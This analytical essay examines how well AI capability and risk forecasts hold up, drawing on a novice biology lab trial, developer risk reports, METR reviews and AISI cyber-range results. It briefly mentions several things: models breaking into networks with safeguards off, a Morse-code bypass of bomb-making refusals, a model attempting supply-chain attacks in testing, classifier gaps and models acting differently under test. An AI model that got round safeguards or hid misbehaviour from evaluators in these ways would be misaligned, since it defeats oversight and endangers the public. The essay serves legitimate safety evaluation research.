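*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training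 and a four-hour course in using AI models, but nobody told them how to do the tasks.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together these tasks are a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended but before it knew which group each participant was in. A change like that would be suspicious in an oil company's lookback, but it can't explain why the forecasts here were too high, because a lower pass mark can only add successes.

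Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

### What people had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. The table gives their median forecasts and the success rates that Active Site assumed when planning the trial.

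| | Internet alone | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were furthest from the result, but they also expected the smallest relative benefit from the models. They erred mainly in predicting that almost a third of beginners would succeed without a model. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

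Nobody had a good base rate for what beginners could do unaided. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, says experts had disagreed strongly about it. The trial has now provided a figure, which may be as useful to later forecasters as the comparison between the groups.

The superforecasters did well here but not on AI benchmarks, where their caution hurt their forecasts. The same caution may have helped in this trial because the models made so little difference.

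A forecaster who concluded from the virology test that experts underestimate AI, and raised the 27% forecast to compensate, would have ended up further from the result. Hong and colleagues point to a different precedent, research showing that forecasters usually overestimate the effects social science experiments will find.

### What nine successes can show

The trial clearly refutes the forecast of 27% for the models of mid-2025. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 participants with models would have completed the core tasks. Only four did, and the chance of four or fewer is about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, about 12 would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer is about 1 in 280. The trial doesn't rule out the median forecast of 12% for the internet group. At that rate, about nine people would have succeeded. Five did, and the chance of five or fewer is about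 9%.

These calculations test only the medians, but respondents also gave ranges. A respondent with a median of 27% and a low figure of 4% was wrong about the most likely result but not necessarily overconfident.

It is much less certain whether the models helped at all. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models greatly reducing the success rate, more than doubling it, or anything in between. If the true rates were 4% with the internet alone and 8% with models, there would be about a 25% chance of four or fewer successes with models and about a 20% chance of five or more without them. The chance of both is about 5%, so a doubling is near the limit of what is consistent with the results.

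The overestimated base rate caused much of this uncertainty. Active Site needed about 75 people in each group to detect the rise it had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, by the method used earlier to compare two periods of drilling.

Individual tasks had more successes and so give more information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the completion rates.

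| Task | Internet alone | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. If the models made no difference and the tasks were independent, one group or the other would lead on at least four tasks about 38% of the time. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the internet group.

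Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. After seeing the low success rates, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish it.

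### How forecasters revised their risk estimates

Parry and colleagues had asked the same people to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters of the trial, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

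These changes are small for people who had expected 27% and seen 5%. They may still be reasonable, because the trial tested only whether beginners could do the work, while the definition includes laboratory accidents and trained biologists could also cause an outbreak.

The two surveys are harder to reconcile with each other. In the first, the median expert said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. By the second, o3 had matched them, yet the median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline. The respondents were not the same, and some may have trusted safeguards more by then, since OpenAI had started treating its newest models as High in biology. But people may also attach less importance to a test once a model has passed it. If so, experts' forecasts of how risky a capability would be are a poor guide to what the same experts will think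 once a model has it.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if success in the laboratory was 50%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which people expected about 27% success with models but still gave a risk of 0.3%. One difference is that they had also expected 12% of beginners to succeed without a model, so they forecast a smaller benefit. Events in 2028 are unlikely to show which estimate was better.

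### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

The gap between test scores and practical uplift also appears outside this trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices working on computer-based biology tasks were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. Active Site's pooled estimate for laboratory work was about 1.4 times. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures can't be compared closely, but models seem to have helped far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

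One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. Another explanation is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

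Participants may also have elicited less help than the models could give. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models came to think that models would have helped more.

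In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, showed that bad advice was part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on choosing which pieces to join and how, a step of the DNA task that needs no manual skill.

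The original analysis had counted this step as a success for 56 of the 60 participants who ordered materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to come from poor bench work. But the notebooks showed that many people had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. In a recount of each person's last attempt, 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method, leaving only 29 who could have succeeded.

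| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made choices that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Like a good analysis of dry holes, the recount changes which condition is identified as the cause of the failures. It also has the same limitation, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have failed in the lab work, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. The 41% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what everyone could have done with good advice.

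Better advice on this step alone could not have made the 27% forecast correct. Only 18% of the participants with models completed the virus task, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly.

SecureBio's researchers have also questioned how much protection inexperience offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that discussions of risk often confuse these skills with expert judgement, which takes years to develop. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, far more than Active Site had anticipated. But only about one in eight produced a virus in the time available, even with equipment and materials supplied.

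### Newer models and later trials

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also cope much better with badly written questions, which beginners often write. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit. But the evidence so far is about the quality of the models' answers, and the 2025 trial gives reason to be cautious about inferring practical results from good answers.

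After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues had published their analysis.

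This prediction would be easy to check. If the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 would produce about five successes on average, and the chance of 11 or more would be about 2%. Seeing 11 or more would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasters had overcorrected for their mistake in 2025.

New AI models can come out before a trial's results are published, a problem that oil explorers do not have. The oil in a trap stays the same while a company analyses its well, but four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The first trial cost $1.9 million, far less than a typical offshore well, and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be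 fairly cheap.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People who are better at using models, or who have software built to guide them, might gain more. People with some training in biology might also gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and recognise bad answers. METR thinks trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

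Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial. Another team plans a trial that would test the link between benchmark scores and practical ability more directly. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia will randomly assign about 150 biology students to use either a leading model or a web search. The students will write or correct laboratory instructions, and professional scientists will then try to carry these out with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them. Because professionals will do the bench work, students' poor laboratory skills cannot obscure good advice from a model, but the study will not show whether the students could have followed the instructions themselves.

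## What AI safety evaluations predict, and how far it has been checked

Unlike the forecasters in the laboratory trial, AI developers seldom make numerical predictions when they judge how dangerous a model is. Most statements about abilities and risks in their safety documents describe the current model or explain a precaution, so later events can rarely show whether those statements were right.

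OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do now, so a Critical rating does not predict whether anyone will use the model to attack a hospital, or when a rival will build one as capable.

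While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and stepped up its testing of safeguards. In September it rated the model Critical. The warning was consistent with that outcome, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it included no probability. OpenAI could have written the same sentence if it thought a Critical rating was 10% likely, which would give a Brier score of 0.81, or 90% likely, which would give 0.01. OpenAI also assigned the rating itself, so the outcome was not decided independently.

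Anthropic's main safety document, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), is also hard to score. It presents its case as a series of claims, several of which concern misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

| Statement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Precaution | Nothing, without a probability |
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Present-tense finding | Better tests of the same model |
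| Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is "very unlikely" | Judgement about the present | Discovery of such misalignment |
| Anthropic's safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment | Prediction | Cases in which the safeguards fail |

Anthropic gives four arguments for the "very unlikely" in the third row. They are based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. From two of these, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

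As with the conditions for oil at Lantern, the combined effect of the four arguments depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50%, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower it to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If all four rest on one assumption, such as that tests would expose a misaligned model, the probability may be no lower than 20%.

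### Revised judgements

No developer appears to publish probabilities for its threshold judgements that outsiders could score, or a lookback on its earlier judgements. In September, Cotra (2026) complained more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described three ways of measuring a model that already exists: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour.

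Anthropic has at least revised some ratings in public. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The new rating covers newer models, so the change is not an admission of error. Anthropic also changed an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Classifiers are automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. This second change is closer to a lookback, since Anthropic compared a past judgement with what it later learned about the same period.

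Such comparisons become harder when a developer changes the threshold. Between its two risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An auditor would have to score each earlier judgement against the old wording, just as an oil company has to judge a well against the minimum field size it set before drilling.

### An outside opinion

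METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times between May and November 2026. Each time it agreed with the overall rating, but with serious reservations. Its role resembled an assurance team's, except that METR had no say in Anthropic's final judgement.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

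METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. This lookback covers only one judgement. It supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasoning, much as a geologist can misread a seismic survey and still be right that there is oil.

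The October review covered misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

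METR had more access for the November review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If people with extensive private data can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody can reliably score a forecast of when a model will cross it.

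Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

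Another weakness of the October conclusion is that the low risk depends mainly on the model's limited ability, so it lasts only until a more capable model arrives. In cybersecurity, that took about two months.

### The network that fell on first use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range based on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

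AISI then built Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. The goal was to take administrative control of its research section without human help. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

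| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In July, a tester might have concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's results that OpenAI's models could not break into such a network, but that would have been true only until about September.

More attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped predict what GPT-6 Astra would do. If Sol had failed 20 times out of 20, Laplace's rule would have put its chance of success on the next attempt at 1/22, or about 5%, but that estimate applies only to Sol. Using it for Astra is like using a success rate from one basin to forecast wells in another.

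AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) carried a news agency report that the speed of progress had surprised the institute. AISI does not seem to have published a forecast with a date or a probability, so its expectation can't be scored. Still, its surprise shows that expert testers with direct access to models underestimated progress, as many of the surveyed forecasters did.

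The test conditions limit what the result means for real networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use.
- The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
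- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

These conditions made the task easier than attacking the same network with active defenders. Most real organisations also use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, and many have old, neglected systems that may be easier to attack. AISI noted that the models might have done better with improved software tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the models could do to a real company.

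GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on one network are like twelve wells drilled into the same reservoir. They leave little doubt that the model can solve Zero Energy but are much weaker evidence about other networks. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs. If there were three such runs and all would have failed if completed, including them would lower its success rate to 11 out of 14, or 79%.

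Neither of the two newer models failed a completed run on the range, so success rate no longer distinguishes them, though time and cost still do. The median cost of a success was about 60% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### Whether there was a warning

Developers test for milder abilities, known as precursors, that should appear before dangerous ones. They hope that detecting a precursor will give them time to add safeguards before a later model shows the dangerous ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the time between tests, or the dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursor.

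*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state the assumptions behind such a plan. Developers assume that they have chosen the right precursor, that their testers can elicit it, and that the dangerous ability requires sufficiently more computing power than the precursor. They also assume that forecasts based on their tests are accurate enough to rely on. A new training method could undermine all these assumptions by producing a more capable model without more computing power.

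In cybersecurity, an early warning came in April, when Mythos Preview solved the weaker network. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical about five months later. AISI had spent about that long building Zero Energy, a harder test.

Partial results can give more warning than a pass-or-fail score. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 had no complete solutions, so a pass-or-fail score would not have shown its progress.

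The arithmetic is the same as for a prospect that needs several geological conditions. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps and has the same independent chance of completing each one. It would finish the attack 3% of the time at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 72% at 99%. A small improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. This is only a rough guide, because real models can retry steps or find ways round them. The calculation is also harder to apply to Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route and so had no fixed list of steps to count.

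Tests by the security company Irregular show a less abrupt change between the same two model generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already succeeding at some challenges, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded two to four and a half times as often. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These gains are large, but a forecaster who had followed such scores would have had more evidence than one who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy.

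The difficulty labels are predictions of how hard models will find each challenge, and they were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. These differences could be luck if each group contains few challenges. Otherwise, the people who graded the challenges could not reliably tell which ones a model would find hard, which weakens any forecast that assumes models will master them in order from easy to hard.

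The zeros in the last row, like GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, are not permanent. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test. ExploitBench was too easy to measure the model's progress, and the test in the last row was too hard.

### Forecasts from trends in test scores

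Evaluators often avoid forecasting from their own measurements. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its cyber tests, and it later measured smaller gaps. But AISI warned that its latest measurement "is not predictive" of whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability. If the 2025 lag held for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and July 2027. AISI has not made this prediction, though it could be scored.

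In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts with dates. They used release dates to project how highly people would rate future models in side-by-side comparisons, then used those projected ratings to predict benchmark scores. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

The results Epoch AI collected for the end of 2025 allow a rough check. The survey column gives the median forecast from AI Digest's respondents, who answered at about the same time.

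| | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (single forecast) | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcome on SWE-bench Verified was 27 percentage points above the low-elicitation forecast and 6 below the high-elicitation one. The high-elicitation forecast is the fairer comparison because the best published scores usually reflect a good deal of effort. But an analyst could choose either forecast to argue that the method was too cautious or too optimistic. The solution is to decide which forecast to use before the result is known, just as oil exploration studies need to decide in advance whether success means geological or economic success.

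The Cybench forecasts were too low at both levels of elicitation, and the RE-Bench forecast missed by more. Models had scored 0.61 on RE-Bench at the start of 2025 and were forecast to gain 0.12, but they gained 0.52. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, with a score of 1, around December 2026. A model did so about a year earlier, though on an incomplete set of tasks.

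They had named a likely cause in advance, which was that their method did not account for developers giving models much more computing power during a task. Stating this limitation was useful, but they did not widen the forecast to reflect it. An oil company does much the same when it notes that a prospect may extend into the next block but leaves the extra volume out of its range.

The formula was slightly closer than the survey on two of the benchmarks and much further off on RE-Bench. Three related outcomes are too few to choose between the methods. Pimpale and colleagues also gave wide ranges for when models would reach higher scores. For a score of 90% with high elicitation, the 95% range was October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. Ranges of two and three years are of limited help to a developer deciding which safeguards to have ready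 for its next model.

### Predicting rare answers

A forecast about an existing model is easier, because the forecaster does not have to guess what developers will invent. But a safety test may use a few thousand questions, while the public may ask billions, so an answer too rare to appear in the test could still appear many times in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict this. The researchers estimate the probability that each question will draw out the unwanted behaviour. They can measure some very small probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to occur, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. They then find the highest probability in samples of different sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger samples.

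Suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer to any question is one in a million among 100 questions and one in 100,000 among 1,000. If it keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be one in 100 among a million. Asking each of the first 1,000 questions once would have only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, even if every question were as bad as the worst one. But a user who found the worst of the million questions and asked it 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

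Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking steps to gain power. Among forecasts made from safety tests, this is the closest to a proper lookback, because the method gives a number and the larger sample soon provides the outcome to compare it with.

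The method succeeds partly because the model stays the same between the forecast and the result, and the larger sample contains the same kinds of question. This is like predicting the rest of an oilfield from its first few wells. Users who deliberately search for a weakness may ask questions unlike any in the sample, and a new model needs a new forecast. The optimizer's curse can also affect the method if the probabilities are noisy estimates, because the forecast relies on the highest of them.

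### Seven systems with both measurements

Longer-range forecasts need a long, consistent record of past models, and the public record is sparse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data but became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems and the evidence available by 12 August 2026.

A common way to forecast ability is to measure how it has grown with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and extend the trend. Costa measured ability by METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

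Of the 62 systems, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. If the two kinds of data were unrelated, about 18 would have had both. The overlap is small because METR's measurements in the sample were all of closed models, and companies that keep their models closed often keep their compute figures private too. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate, so a trend based on the seven would leave out the newest models, which matter most to a forecast.

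METR's time horizon measure has also changed. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. If a forecaster correctly predicted three doublings on the old version, an eightfold rise, the new version would show a rise of about 12-fold. An auditor who overlooked the change would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had underestimated progress. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the rise on the new version could be anything from 8-fold to 18-fold.

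Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results were about as diverse as if they had come from fewer than two equally large sources. The 52 METR results share tasks and methods, so a fault in either could affect all of them. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible, but argues that other groups should run similar programmes alongside it.

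Costa chose the systems for the audit rather than sampling at random, so the percentages describe only those systems, not AI testing as a whole. They also cover only public evidence. Developers know how much compute they used and have many unpublished test results, so they could check their own past forecasts against far better data than outsiders have.

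## Could AI capability predictions be audited like wells?

An oil company chooses where and how deep to drill, and within months it knows whether oil flows. Drilling cannot change what lies in the rock. An AI test is less conclusive, because the result depends on how hard the testers try, which safeguards are active and possibly how the model behaves when it detects a test. Careful design could deal with some of these differences, but others would limit what an audit could show.

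### A failed test is weaker evidence than a dry hole

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". It mentions a system that was discovered, only after its release, to consistently give instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code.

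Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting the result of a specified test instead of the model's limits. "The model will complete at least 80 of 100 tasks with $50 of computing per attempt" can be scored as right or wrong, even if someone later gets better results from the model. Oil companies accept a similar restriction when they score a well drilled on the flank of a structure only against the forecast for the flank.

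The budget can determine whether a capability forecast is right. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that directs Astra and other models through long tasks, solved nine for $1,888. A forecast that AI would solve at least eight was therefore right with a budget of $2,000 and wrong with a budget of $100. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil also used models from Anthropic and Google, so the two extra solutions may not be due only to better elicitation of Astra. A forecast has to specify the permitted models and tools as well as the budget.

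A fixed sum also buys more as models improve. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil solved seven of ten problems for $3,200, about 90 times what Astra spent to solve seven in October. The problems were different, but a forecaster who fixes a budget in dollars has to predict costs too. A dollar budget is reasonable for questions about misuse, since a criminal's money would also buy more.

### Too few independent results

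A lookback measures the forecaster's accuracy, so it can combine results from different cases. ExxonMobil's lookback pooled 553 wells in very different places. Forecasts about successive AI models can likewise go into one record, provided that the same people or the same method produced them. Pooling is necessary because developers replace their models within months, too soon for anyone to collect hundreds of results on one.

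Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release. A forecast made three years ahead may have no usable test left to settle it. Whoever replaces a test should first run the old and new versions on the same models. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in how two versions stretch the scale would take roughly 23–31 systems tested on both, while the comparison of METR's two versions had seven.

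Correlation is harder to fix. Suppose an auditor has 30 forecasts in three groups of ten, such as ten cybersecurity tests on each of three generations of models. One unexpected advance would affect most of the forecasts in a group. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5 and the groups are independent of one another, the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information is

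30 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 30 ÷ 5.5, or about 5.5

The same formula shows how much the grouping matters.

| 30 forecasts, correlation 0.5 within groups | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
|---|---|
| 30 groups of one | 30 |
| Ten groups of three | 15 |
| Three groups of ten | 5.5 |
| One group of 30 | 1.9 |

Asking 100 questions per group instead of ten would raise the total only from 5.5 to 5.9, while adding a fourth group of ten questions would raise it to 7.3. An auditor should therefore spread questions over more years, subjects and developers before adding questions about the same models.

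The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with EU law, gives an idea of how fast results could accumulate. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on severe risks, the lead drafters say they assumed that 5–15 companies would have the obligations it covers. If ten companies each made forecasts about four kinds of risk twice a year, the register would gain 80 forecasts a year. If the ten forecasts about each risk in each half-year are treated as a correlated group, the 80 are equivalent to about 15 independent forecasts.

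At that rate, based on the sample sizes worked out earlier, it would take about three years to find that events given a 30% chance happen half the time, and nearly 12 years to find that they happen 40% of the time. Both figures are optimistic, because a general speed-up in AI would also make outcomes correlated across groups. A register could expose a large bias soon enough to be useful, but probably not a small one.

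Researchers can get many more results by repeating training under controlled conditions. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, would appear in training runs with the same settings but different random starting points. Predictions based on an early sign inside the model had a correlation of 0.977 with the actual timing and a typical lead of 975 training steps. A simple rule based on the model's overall error was equally accurate but gave only 50 steps' notice.

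The researchers also blocked the ability in 18 runs to test their method for false alarms. It raised none, although with 18 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. A list of thresholds that models have crossed lacks such controls, so it cannot show how often warnings were false. But nobody can afford to train a leading model dozens of times for this purpose, and induction heads are far simpler than the ability to attack a network.

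AI auditors can randomly choose which forecasts to check, an option oil companies lack. A company drills the prospects it likes best, so its lookback covers a biased selection. An auditor could collect forecasts for 40 tests, then run ten chosen at random. The forecasters would not know in advance which ten would count, and the results would be a fair sample of all 40.

### Harm that safeguards prevent

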